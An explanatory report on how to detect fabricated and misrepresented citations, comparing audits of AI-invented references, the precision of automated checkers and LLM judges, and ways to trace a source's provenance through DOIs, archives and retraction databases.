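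Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that considerable detail about the audit's method was missing. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the audit counted every fabricated reference equally, whether or not the paper's conclusions depended on it. Neither objection changes the direction of the trend, because the audit used the same system throughout and the rate rose about twelvefold. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the library indexes may explain part of the rise.

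### From 17% to 0.14% in the same fifty papers

The clearest case of an audit going wrong is one that İlter published and later corrected. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models led to nothing, or 939 of the 5,514 that the program had extracted from the PDFs. All 939 flags turned out to be wrong when İlter traced them in a second audit, which read the authors' source files. The new program confirmed 652 as the works cited. Another 208 had no counterpart in the papers' reference lists and were probably scraps of tables and captions. The other 79 included web pages and real works with a wrong identifier, and İlter judged none of them fabricated.

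The corrected figure is 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, and without those papers the rate would have been about 0.02%. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval, which treats references as independent. The rate may also be a little low, because the program would have passed a real title with invented authors. İlter based most of the verdicts on the record the program had found and on general knowledge of the literature, and no second person checked them.

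The second program was far better than the first but still poor at locating fabrications. It marked 49 references as not found or as having an identifier that belonged to another work, and only five of those were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. To find all 13, İlter had to go through 326 references, about 4% of which were fabricated.

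An agency that receives a scanned letter or a PDF report is in the same position as İlter was in the first audit. A 17% fabrication rate from such material deserves very little trust if nobody has checked the flags by hand.

### Counting the same conference twice

The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues at GPTZero scanned 4,841 of them with a checking tool the company sells and, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, listed 100 references that a person had confirmed as fabricated. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) found that these references came from 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. Russinovich and colleagues ran RefChecker over the proceedings and reported that roughly one paper in twenty had at least two likely fabricated references. That rate is more than four times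 the one from GPTZero's list, even though it leaves out papers with only one such reference.

The studies differ in what they report, and some differ in how they define a fabricated reference. Shmatko and colleagues write that they found hundreds of fabricated references and printed 100 that a person had verified, so their 1.1% is a minimum. The RefChecker figure is based on verdicts of "likely". Russinovich and colleagues count a reference to a real paper as fabricated if it gets the author list substantially wrong. Shmatko and colleagues count signs of machine generation, such as a first name guessed from an initial, and exclude errors a person could plausibly have made.

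A small rate of false verdicts could also produce much of the higher figure. The conference papers that Xu and colleagues audited had 39 references each on average. If a tool wrongly marked 0.9% of sound references as likely fabrications, and these errors fell at random, about one paper in twenty would have two or more such errors even if no paper contained a fabrication. A rate of 5% of papers is therefore hard to interpret until someone has checked a random sample of the verdicts by hand. RefChecker may have made fewer errors than in this example, and its web search is there to prevent them.

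*Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a milder explanation of the GPTZero list from the NeurIPS organisers. They suggested that an author may have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. This may explain one case, in which a listed paper's authors replied that something had gone wrong in generating the entry. They named the real work they said they had meant, which has the same first author as the false reference but a different title.

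Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference was 0.85% in 2020, before chatbots were common, stayed below 1% through 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. An invalid reference is therefore not, by itself, a sign that a machine wrote the paper. One false title appeared in 16 papers, and Xu and colleagues think it came from the "cite" button on a widely used reviewing site, which returned the wrong title.

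Other computing conferences show a similar rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* counted three fabricated references at the main conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

| Audit | Material | What counted as fabricated | Result |
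|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four collections of papers | Rise in unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical journal articles | Identifier leads elsewhere and no database has the title | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | Title not traceable or badly wrong, after a hand check | 1.61% of papers, 2025 |
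| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Signs of machine generation, confirmed by a person | At least 1.1% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Work doesn't exist or authors substantially wrong, on the tool's verdict | About 5% of papers with two or more |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Main computing education conference, 2026 | Repeated searches fail and some details are demonstrably false | 2.3% of papers |
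| İlter | 50 surveys on arXiv | No such work, judged by hand | 0.14% of references, 8% of papers |

The share of papers with a fabricated reference depends heavily on how long the reference lists are. İlter's surveys average 186 references each, so a fabrication rate of 0.14% of references affected four papers in 50. Calculating what a flag is worth therefore requires the rate per reference, not the rate per paper.

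### Five tools and 104 references

Badalova and Mayr ran their test on 104 references from three scholarly documents and judged 33 problematic and 71 sound. Besides RefChecker, CheckIfExist and HalluCiteChecker, they tried Hallucinator, which looks references up in many databases, and HalRef, which accepts papers formatted in the style of one group of conferences.

A tool's recall is the share of problematic references that it flags, and its false-flag rate is the share of sound references that it flags. The rates in the table come from counts that Badalova and Mayr published. The last two columns give precision, the share of flags that are correct, at base rates of 0.39%, the estimate for arXiv, and 9%, the rate in the South African draft policy.

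| Tool | Flagged, of 33 problematic | Recall | Flagged, of 71 sound | False-flag rate | Precision at 0.39% | Precision at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% | 0.7% | 16% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% | 0.8% | 16% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% | 0.9% | 18% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% | 0.4% | 9% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% | 0.8% | 16% |

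RefChecker missed only one problematic reference in 33, but it also flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false flags but missed nearly half of the problematic references. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones, so in this test its flags were not evidence of a problem.

### Working out what a flag is worth

In the test, 32 of RefChecker's 68 flags (47%) were correct. This rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because Badalova and Mayr chose documents they knew contained fabrications, and nearly a third of the references were problematic.

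Take instead 10,000 references from arXiv papers at the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated. About 39 are fabricated. A tool with RefChecker's recall flags 38 of them. The other 9,961 are sound, and a tool that flags 51% of sound references flags about 5,050. Someone then has roughly 5,090 flags to go through, of which 38 are right, and the precision is 0.7%. As a formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

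The South African draft policy had a much higher base rate, with at least six false references in 67. The same tool would have flagged about six of the false references and 31 of the other 61, so 16% of its flags would have been right. A ministry could have checked all 37 flags in an afternoon and would very probably have caught the problem before publication. If a platform applied the tool to everything its users posted, and references were fabricated at the arXiv rate, it would flag about 130 sound references for each false one it caught.

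The formula also gives the false-flag rate at which half the flags would be right. That happens when the right flags and the wrong flags are equal in number:

false-flag rate = recall × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

With RefChecker's recall and a base rate of 0.39%, a tool could wrongly flag at most 0.38% of sound references, or about one in 260, for half its flags to be right. RefChecker's false-flag rate in the test was more than 130 times as high. At the South African base rate, the tool could wrongly flag 9.5% of sound references and still be right half the time. When fabrication is rare, the false-flag rate has to be roughly no higher than the base rate for half the flags to be right, and extra recall hardly helps. Even if RefChecker had caught all 33 fabricated references in the test, with the same false-flag rate its precision on arXiv papers would still be below 1%.

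The test is too small to rank the tools reliably. Twenty-six of the 33 problematic references came from one document, and all 104 references tested were scholarly. If the 71 sound references were a random sample, RefChecker's true false-flag rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 62%. Across that range, its precision at the arXiv base rate would stay between 0.6% and 1%, so the main result does not depend on the sample size.

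A flag's worth depends on what kind of error it marks. "Problematic" in this test included wrong titles, venues and DOIs as well as works that do not exist, and RefChecker reports minor discrepancies as well as likely fabrications. A user who looked only at its most serious verdict would presumably get far fewer false flags but miss more problematic references. Some flags came from faulty extraction, which a cleaner input file would have avoided.

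### Precision in real audits

Other checkers have raised far fewer false flags than the tools in that test. At ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, GPTZero's tool flagged 9,000 of 700,000 references for a manual check, according to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*. That is 1.3%, so the false-flag rate cannot have been much higher. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) note in *HALLMARK* that the organisers still reported a significant false-positive rate, as the formula predicts for a base rate well below 1%.

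Xu and colleagues tested the same program in both settings, which shows the effect of the base rate. When the program checked references that chatbots had produced, half of which were invented, 98% of the flags they sampled were right. On conference papers it raised 2,530 flags, and a hand check confirmed only 739 (29%). Of the rest, 1,301 turned out to be real publications after a longer search, and 490 were websites, blogs or software. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand valid references in these papers, which is better than the one in 260 worked out above. Most of its flags were still wrong because only about one reference in 3,000 was confirmed to be invalid.

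The computing education audit had a lower yield. Its reviewers confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. Nearly half of the 464 came from a hand check of 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. The largest category among the 828, with 229 cases, was errors in those records, where the printed papers had the authors right. A newsroom that relied on such a database could accuse an author of an error that the publisher had introduced.

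The Lancet audit's reported precision of 91% looks remarkable against these results, especially with a base rate of about four in 100,000. If 9% of its 4,046 findings were wrong, the system wrongly flagged about 360 of 97.1 million references, or fewer than four per million. To achieve this precision, Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if it had a working identifier that belonged to a different work, the mismatch remained after filtering for abbreviations and formatting, and none of four databases contained the title.

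Topaz and colleagues validated the system on 500 records and estimated its precision but not its recall. A system this strict may miss most fabrications, and the comparison with Zhao and colleagues suggests it did. That trade-off makes sense for someone who will name authors in public. It suits an editor less, because an editor can ask an author privately about a doubtful reference and would rather see too many flags than miss a fabrication. The 91% figure also cannot be applied to other material. The same system would check almost nothing in a set of letters whose references have no identifiers.

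### How far better tools would help

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark (a standard test set) of 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are valid and the rest are altered or invented in 14 ways. They used it to compare simple lookups, language models that judge a reference from memory, models that can search databases, and their own program followed by a model. The first two columns below are their measurements on one part of the benchmark, and precision is calculated from the formula.

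| Checker | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision at 0.39% | Precision at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4.3% | 2% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5.0% | 4% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15.4% | 2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41.1% | 0.8% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 47.8% | 0.8% | 17% |
| Lookup program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 3.7% | 9% | 73% |

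Letting a model search the databases raised both its recall and its false-flag rate. Kim and colleagues observed that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned nothing. Simpler tools make the same mistake of treating "not found" as "does not exist". Models used without search often flagged genuine papers published after their training data ended, which would be a serious defect in a public debate, where people cite this year's reports.

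The combination in the last row did best by a wide margin. The program settles the clear cases by looking them up and passes only the unclear ones to a language model. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, and they present its score as an upper limit. The benchmark is also easier than real work, because its valid references are mostly tidy database records of papers from a few large AI conferences, with no errors from PDF extraction and hardly any grey literature. Even if the program matched its benchmark score in real use, nine in ten flags would be wrong at the arXiv base rate.

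A buyer should also ask what a vendor counts as a fabricated reference when it reports recall. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of the checkers changed with the definition, for example when real works cited with inaccurate details were left out. A tool that scores well by catching wrong conference names is of little use to an agency that wants to know whether the evidence behind a claim exists.

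### Base rates outside research papers

None of the audits above covers public comments, Wikipedia or social media, and the few figures for reports come from documents that had already attracted suspicion, such as the South African policy. In another, a 234-page report by the consultancy Deloitte, GPTZero counted 19 fabricated references out of 141, or 13%. Figures from such documents overstate the rate for policy reports in general.

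Zhao and colleagues argue that less supervised kinds of writing probably contain more fabricated references than research papers, which pass through editors and reviewers and can be checked against indexes. That is plausible but unmeasured. The experiments with chatbots may be a better guide for synthetic argumentation. If one letter in ten carried references straight from a chatbot that invented half of them, and the letters were otherwise alike, the base rate would be 5%, more than ten times the rate on arXiv.

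A higher base rate of fabrication makes flags more reliable, but the false-flag rate would probably also be higher in letters and posts. Nearly a fifth of the flags that Xu and colleagues checked by hand were for websites, blogs and software, even though the papers cited mostly journals and conferences. In a letter that cites charity websites and council minutes, a tool built for scholarly references could flag almost every valid entry. Which effect is larger will vary between inboxes, so an agency has to measure how reliable flags are in its own.

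The simplest way to estimate how often references are fabricated is to draw a random sample and check each reference thoroughly by hand before using any tool. If a sample of 300 contains no fabrications, the base rate is very probably below 1%. If it contains 27, the base rate is about 9%, and a flag needs less further checking before it is worth acting on. Checking a random sample of a tool's flags then gives its precision on that material, meaning the share of flags that are correct.

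Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed fabrications are scattered among thousands of references that the tool passed. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of those, found nothing wrong, and took this as a sign of high recall. But they could plausibly have got that result even if up to about 0.75% of the passed references were fabricated. In an audit of 2.2 million references, that would be about 16,000 fabrications, more than twenty times the number they confirmed.

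## Testing whether the source supports the claim

Xu and colleagues rechecked 400 references for works that do not exist and found none. Any of the 400 could still fail to support the claim it is cited for, and no index can show that.

### From the sentence to a verdict

Suppose a letter to a city council contains the sentence "Lower speed limits cut child injuries by 40% and help local shops, so the council should adopt them now", followed by one reference. The existence check has found the source, a study of speed limits.

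The checker first isolates the claim, the part of the sentence that the source is cited to support. The last clause of the letter's sentence is advice to this council, which nobody expects a study to contain, so the checker drops it. That leaves a claim about injuries and a claim about shops, which the checker should judge separately because a study can support one without covering the other. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to isolate the claim. The model cuts the sentence down to what the reference covers and rewords it to begin with "The study". For the letter, it might produce "The study found that lower speed limits cut child injuries by 40% and helped local shops."

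The checker then obtains the full text and looks for passages that bear on the claim. If the source is a web page or preprint that may have changed, the checker works from the version the author read. Programs lose much of their accuracy at this step. He et al. tested their program on papers from library and information science, where three experts had labeled 1,444 citations and marked the relevant sentences in each source. Given the author's original sentence, a conventional search based on matching words found 38% of the marked sentences, and a language model that read the whole article found 50%. The model found 64% when given the reworded claim instead.

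A model may also paraphrase a passage that it should copy, so the program compares every sentence the model returns with the article and discards any it cannot match. Otherwise, the tool could invent a quotation that makes a bad citation look supported.

Next, the checker judges how the passage relates to the claim. Suppose the study reports a 40% fall in injuries in one city and doesn't mention shops. It supports the injury claim for that city, but not for lower limits in general, and it doesn't support the claim about shops.

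The last step is to grade the severity of any error, for which He and colleagues use three grades. A citation is accurate if the claim matches the source in scope and strength. It has a minor error if the source clearly supports part of the claim but the claim goes further. It has a major error if the source is on another subject, never addresses the claim, contains different figures or contradicts the claim. The council letter would get "minor error", although a councillor who cared mainly about shops would find the error serious. The grade measures how far the claim differs from the source, so the checker should separately note how much the argument depends on the claim.

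### When the full text is out of reach

Many journal articles are behind a paywall, so the checker may have only the abstract, a short summary that anyone can read. The abstract may be enough to establish that the source is about something else or that its main finding contradicts the claim. But abstracts leave out most details, so a detail that isn't in the abstract may still be in the article. Even when the abstract seems to support the claim, the article may contain a qualification that the abstract omits.

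He and colleagues trained nine small language models to assign the three grades and compared their performance with abstracts and with full text. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Averaged over the grades, F1 was 0.44 when the models saw the abstract and 0.55 when they saw well-chosen sentences from the full text. When a weaker search selected the full-text sentences, F1 was 0.43 to 0.44, no better than with the abstract. Access to the full text helped only when the program found the right passage. This may be why *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) found that the abstract worked best of three ways of supplying information from the full text.

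An abstract is often enough to catch a citation of the wrong paper. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system that writes research papers and includes a program that compares each citing sentence with the abstract of the cited work. Nguyen and Bagci redirected five citations to papers that did not support them. The program caught all five in each of three runs and raised no false flags on six sound citations. The test is tiny, but the program can usefully answer "unverifiable" as well as "supported" or "unsupported". A checker without the full text needs that option, just as an existence check needs "not checked".

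Before settling for less than the full text, the checker can look for a free copy that the author has posted, try a library, or ask whoever made the claim to quote the passage.

### Nine ways to misrepresent a source

If a tool reports only "unsupported", the reader has to work out what is wrong with the citation. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts miscitations into nine categories and introduces a benchmark called VeriCite. The table shows the number of citations in each category and the range of F1 scores for eight language models, which could reason before answering.

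| Category | What is wrong | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Nothing in the source supports the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Numeric error | A figure, date or quantity differs | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | The claim reverses the finding | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity error | A name, place, method or similar detail is wrong | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Tortured phrase | An odd substitute replaces a standard term | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
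| Over-generalization | The claim is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | The claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | The source covers only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | None of the above fits | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |

A changed number is easy to catch. If 30% of participants in a study had side effects and the citing author writes 50%, a checker only has to compare two figures. Over-generalization is harder to catch. One example in VeriCite presents a finding about analysing sentiment on Twitter as a finding about all social media. Nearly every word of the claim has a counterpart in the source, so the checker has to notice that the claim is broader.

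Liu and colleagues also collected real cases. One article justified holding three focus groups by citing a study that had supposedly recommended that number. The study had only counted the focus groups in 220 papers, finding between 1 and 96 per paper, and had made no recommendation. Its researchers later examined 205 articles that referred to it and found that about half had presented this kind of description as advice. In another case, a sentence about organic materials in electronics cited a paper on moth pheromones. A fault in the DOI system had led thousands of unrelated papers to cite it. The moth paper is real, so the reference could easily pass an existence check.

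Most of the errors in the benchmark are deliberate. Some come from an earlier collection of distorted citations, which two researchers sorted into the categories. For the rest, annotators turned questions and answers about language-processing papers into correct citing sentences, then altered each one to fit a category. Every model received the sentence, the relevant passage and the definitions, and chose one of ten labels. The models did not have to find the passage, which was the step that gave He and colleagues the most trouble.

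A model that scores low on a hard category may still have detected the errors but mislabeled them. For example, it may have labeled an over-generalization as partial evidence, which would still lead someone to look at the citation. Liu and colleagues therefore also merged the nine error categories into one, and reported that the models distinguished correct citations from incorrect ones 95% to 98% of the time. That result conflicts with the table. Merging the error categories can't change the F1 for "correct", and a model with an F1 of 0.78 to 0.86 for that category must have misjudged between about 8% and 20% of the 1,453 citations. Until someone explains the discrepancy, 80% to 92% is the safer estimate of the models' accuracy.

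Letting a model reason before it answers helped most with the hard categories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 0.03 on over-generalization without reasoning and 0.39 with it. Buyers should ask vendors which setting they used.

Some of the models' mistakes are disagreements about how strict to be. An annotator changed a sentence to credit a dataset with 300 more annotations than its predecessor, when the true difference was 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference correctly but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation, as many editors would. Qwen-3.6-Plus identified "device learning" in place of "machine learning" but treated it as a typo. GPT-6.1-sol was stricter than the annotators and rejected a sentence because the passage only implied one detail. Annotators also disagreed with each other. When two of them labeled the same 49 sentences, their agreement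 was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Strict judges and lenient ones

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, measured this difference in strictness. They had AI write a long report with sources on each of 25 topics, from black holes to Pokémon, and altered about 60% of the claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date or exaggerating a result. This gave them 624 claim-source pairs. Eight AI judges decided whether each source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported it.

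One altered claim is that the Taylor series, a tool from calculus, is a *finite* sum of terms used to approximate a function. The cited online calculus textbook covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so it doesn't support the claim. Someone who checks only that the textbook covers the right subject would miss the error.

The judges' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the margins of error all overlapped. Only about 115 of the 624 claims had factual support, too few to rank the judges. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest but was not measurably better at judging support. The judges did differ on relevance, where GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest, had the highest score, 0.91.

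Six models proposed the reference labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the disagreements. The two judges with the highest scores, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, were among those six, which may have raised their scores. Since only 18% of the pairs passed on support, many unaltered claims must have failed too. Either the report cited its sources poorly to begin with, or the labels are strict.

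Judges with similar F1 scores made different mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of the supported claims, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini also accepted about 71 of the 509 unsupported claims, whereas GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 12. An editor who wants to miss as few unsupported claims as possible might choose GPT-OSS-120B. A platform that attaches public labels to posts could not, because it would wrongly label nearly half of the posts that cited a source properly.

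All the judges were good at spotting altered claims, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all reversed claims. Their main failure, as Leung and colleagues point out, was rejecting sound citations. The judges date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may do better.

### How often people misquote their sources

The best measurements of how often people misrepresent their sources come from medicine. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared journal articles with the works they cited, and estimated an error rate of 25.4%, split roughly equally between major and minor errors. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations and estimated that 16.9% were inaccurate, including 8.0% with major errors.

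The two figures differ because they were calculated differently, not because authors have become more careful. Most of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of entries in the reference list. Authors cite each entry about one and a half times on average, and any of those citations can be wrong, so this method gives a higher rate. For the new review, Baethge and Jergas divided by the number of citations in the text, estimating that number where a study didn't give it. When they recalculated the original 28 studies the same way, the rate was 17.0%. They found no improvement over roughly 40 years. A checker who tests citations one at a time should therefore compare the results with 17%, even though the 25% figure is better known. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure near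 25% for science in general, but these reviews cover only medicine.

The individual studies varied widely, and reviewers agree less about minor errors than major ones. The total also includes about 5% of citations that cite a review article instead of the original research. Medical journals consider this a fault, but few people would object to it in a letter to a council. For public argument, 8% is probably the fairer comparison. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of the wrong citations were highly important to the article's message and 5% were negligible.

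At these rates, a failed support check is very weak evidence that a machine wrote the text. A flag is also more likely to be correct than in an existence check, because miscitation is far more common than fabrication. The table applies the precision formula to two of the judges that Leung and colleagues tested, counting each citation a judge rejected as a flag.

| Judge | Unsupported claims caught | Sound citations flagged | Precision if 8% are wrong | Precision if 17% are wrong |
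|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86% | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 47% | 15% | 30% |

Even with the stricter judge, about one flag in seven would be correct at the 8% rate, compared with fewer than 1% of RefChecker's flags for fabricated references at the arXiv rate. The real figures would probably be lower than those in the table, because authors' own errors are often subtler than the ones Leung and colleagues planted.

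### Real sources that do not contain the claim

The clearest evidence on AI-written text meant for the public comes from Wikipedia. Wiki Education, which brings university students and other new editors to the site, used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to screen the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking them, and the organisation published the results in January 2026 in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

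The staff had expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the 178 articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. A language model can make this error without opening a source, because picking a work on the right subject is much easier than knowing what is in it. AI research tools that search the web before writing can make the same kind of error.

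The failure rate is far above the one in six for medical journals, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the Wikipedia authors were mostly beginners and failures were counted by article. The staff reviewed only articles that the detector had flagged, so the study doesn't show how often the unflagged ones would have failed. It covers chatbot use up to mid-2025. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, an update published in July 2026, still reported that chatbots frequently cite sources that do not contain the claim. The English Wikipedia had banned editors from adding chatbot text in March.

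When Pangram flags text in a live article, Wiki Education's staff now remove it and ask the person who added it to quote the paragraph behind each claim. If they can, the text may go back. The person who should already have read the source therefore has to find the passage, which also helps with paywalled sources. An agency with thousands of anonymous comments could use this method only for the few that matter most. Wiki Education is also looking for a way to compare claims with sources automatically across Wikipedia.

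### Whether the easy part is worth catching

Mohammad Hosseini, the research integrity specialist who criticised the Lancet audit, told Retraction Watch that counting invented references was "low-hanging fruit". Hosseini sees a larger problem in AI-generated citations of real works that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and says "we are far from being able to even detect them". The Wikipedia figures support the claim that this problem is larger. About 12 of the 178 articles (7%) had an invented source, while about 119 (two-thirds) failed verification. Even if all 12 were among the 119, a perfect check for whether sources exist would have found only about one in ten of the failing articles.

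AI judges in 2026 catch most unsupported claims when they have the right passage, though they also reject many supported ones. He and colleagues' full procedure, from isolating the claim to grading it, reached an F1 of 0.69 with the best model, compared with 0.75 when people had prepared the claims and passages. These scores are good enough for choosing which citations a person should read, but not for accusing anyone.

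Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to recheck what they have already published. Topaz argues that thousands of invented references are already in the literature and will remain there however much the models improve. These checks are also practical because an author can answer the charge that a work does not exist only by producing it, but may defend a generous reading of a real study for weeks. Since nobody can have read an invented source, the citations around it should also be checked to see whether they support the claims made.

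Correcting a false reference doesn't settle whether the source supports the claim, as the American teen pregnancy notice showed. After confirming that the sources exist, the checker should read those behind the claims the argument depends on, starting with claims that contain figures. He and colleagues suggest the same priority for journals that cannot check every citation. For a policy report with 60 references, that might mean reading ten sources properly, which one person can do in a day or two.

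## Tracing where a source came from

An argument can be weak even if all ten of its sources support the claims they are cited for. A journal may have retracted one of the studies, the author of another may have changed a figure, and three of the reports may have copied a figure from the same press release. To find these problems, a checker needs to know who published each source and when, whether anyone has changed or withdrawn it since, and where the claim first appeared.

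### From a post to the first count

Suppose a widely shared post claims that 53 papers at a leading AI conference cited studies that don't exist, and includes a screenshot of a headline but no link. The post is a hypothetical example, but it uses a real number.

A search for the number and the conference leads to an article about NeurIPS that Fortune published on 21 January 2026. Researchers sometimes stop there, as Liu and colleagues, who built the VeriCite benchmark, did when they cited only this article for the figure of 53. But Fortune was reporting GPTZero's work, and Zhao and colleagues cite the company's own report. The search can end with that report because it lists the references behind the number, and anyone can open one of the papers and look for them.

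The original source gives 53 as a minimum because it covers only references that a person had verified, so the post should say "at least 53". The South African count is also missing the words "at least".

A trail like this is most likely to break at the post, because a screenshot has no link and often no date. The next weak point is the news item, since many news items name an organisation without linking to its document, and some get the number wrong, as Retraction Watch apparently did with the Lancet audit's total. Further back, reports often cite other reports. A checker who can't reach the original source can accurately report "the earliest appearance found", with its date. Five news items that all rely on one report count as one source.

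### What the records show

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DOI registration | A member of a registration agency deposited this title under this identifier | Whether anyone reviewed the work |
| Publisher's metadata | What the publisher reported about authors, dates and references | Whether the article matches |
| Retraction data | The publisher withdrew the work, and often why | Whether works without a notice are sound |
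| Web archive capture | What a page contained when the archive visited it | Whether the content was true, and what the page contained at other times |
| Signed content credentials | Which device or program signed a file, and whether the file has changed since | Whether the scene or the caption is honest |

A false claim can have all five records in perfect order, because none of them depends on whether the claim is true.

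Crossref (2026), the main agency that registers DOIs for scholarly works, had 186 million records on 25 July. A breakdown it published in April listed 123 million journal articles and fewer than one million report titles among 182 million records. A DOI therefore usually identifies the publisher of a journal article, but policy reports often have no DOI. In 2025 Crossref's members deposited 1.8 million records for older works, so a record's registration date may be much later than the article's publication date. They also updated 78.8 million records that year, more than six times as many as they added, so a checker should save a dated copy of the record.

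The same statistics show that 96% of the DOIs looked up at Crossref in 2023 matched a record, compared with 91% in 2025, when about 300 million lookups failed. Crossref's totals don't separate invented DOIs from mistyped ones or those registered elsewhere, so the change can't be used to measure fabrication.

Crossref doesn't correct what publishers send. According to its documentation, "metadata accuracy depends on the quality of metadata provided by our members". Crossref's *new tool to report on completeness of open research information globally* gives each of its 23,000 members a public page showing how fully they supply up to 11 kinds of information, including references and abstracts. Because the page measures only completeness, a publisher can score well even if its entries are wrong.

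A journal's name is weak evidence of who published an article, because fraudsters set up websites that imitate real journals and publish unreviewed papers under those journals' names. Retraction Watch listed more than 450 of these "hijacked" journals in summer 2026. The checker can compare the publisher in the DOI record with the publisher named on the journal's genuine site.

### Sources that change

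An article may change after someone cites it. İlter's first audit is still on arXiv, but a link without a version number now opens the corrected version. A reader who follows such a link from an old post quoting the original 17% could conclude that the post's author invented the figure. arXiv numbers and keeps every version, so the checker can see which one was current when the post appeared.

Most websites don't keep old versions of their pages, so a checker has to rely on a web archive. The largest, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, passed a trillion saved pages in October 2025. Each capture is dated, so a checker can use captures to show that a page existed at a certain time or that its wording changed between two dates. An archive may have nothing for pages behind a paywall or on sites that block its crawler, so a missing capture is not evidence that a page never existed.

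Captures can also preserve evidence from databases. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) reported false citation records and linked to an archived copy of a Crossref entry from May 2022, which credited one article with 107 citations. The publisher responsible has since corrected its records, so the live entry may no longer show the problem.

### Retractions

A retraction is a publisher's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Checking that the paper exists and supports the claim would not reveal a retraction, but looking for a notice takes seconds when the source has a DOI.

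Crossref acquired Retraction Watch's database in 2023 and opened it to everyone. By summer 2026 it held more than 66,000 retractions. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* gives a total of more than 130,000 for a rival open database, which draws on more sources and also includes withdrawn works. Checkers who report "no retractions" should name the database they searched.

Retraction flags are good where they exist, but authors often don't look at them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex had 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted. Even so, 212 of the 397 (53%) were cited by later work a year or more after their retraction. Of the 24 such citations that the researchers confirmed individually, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

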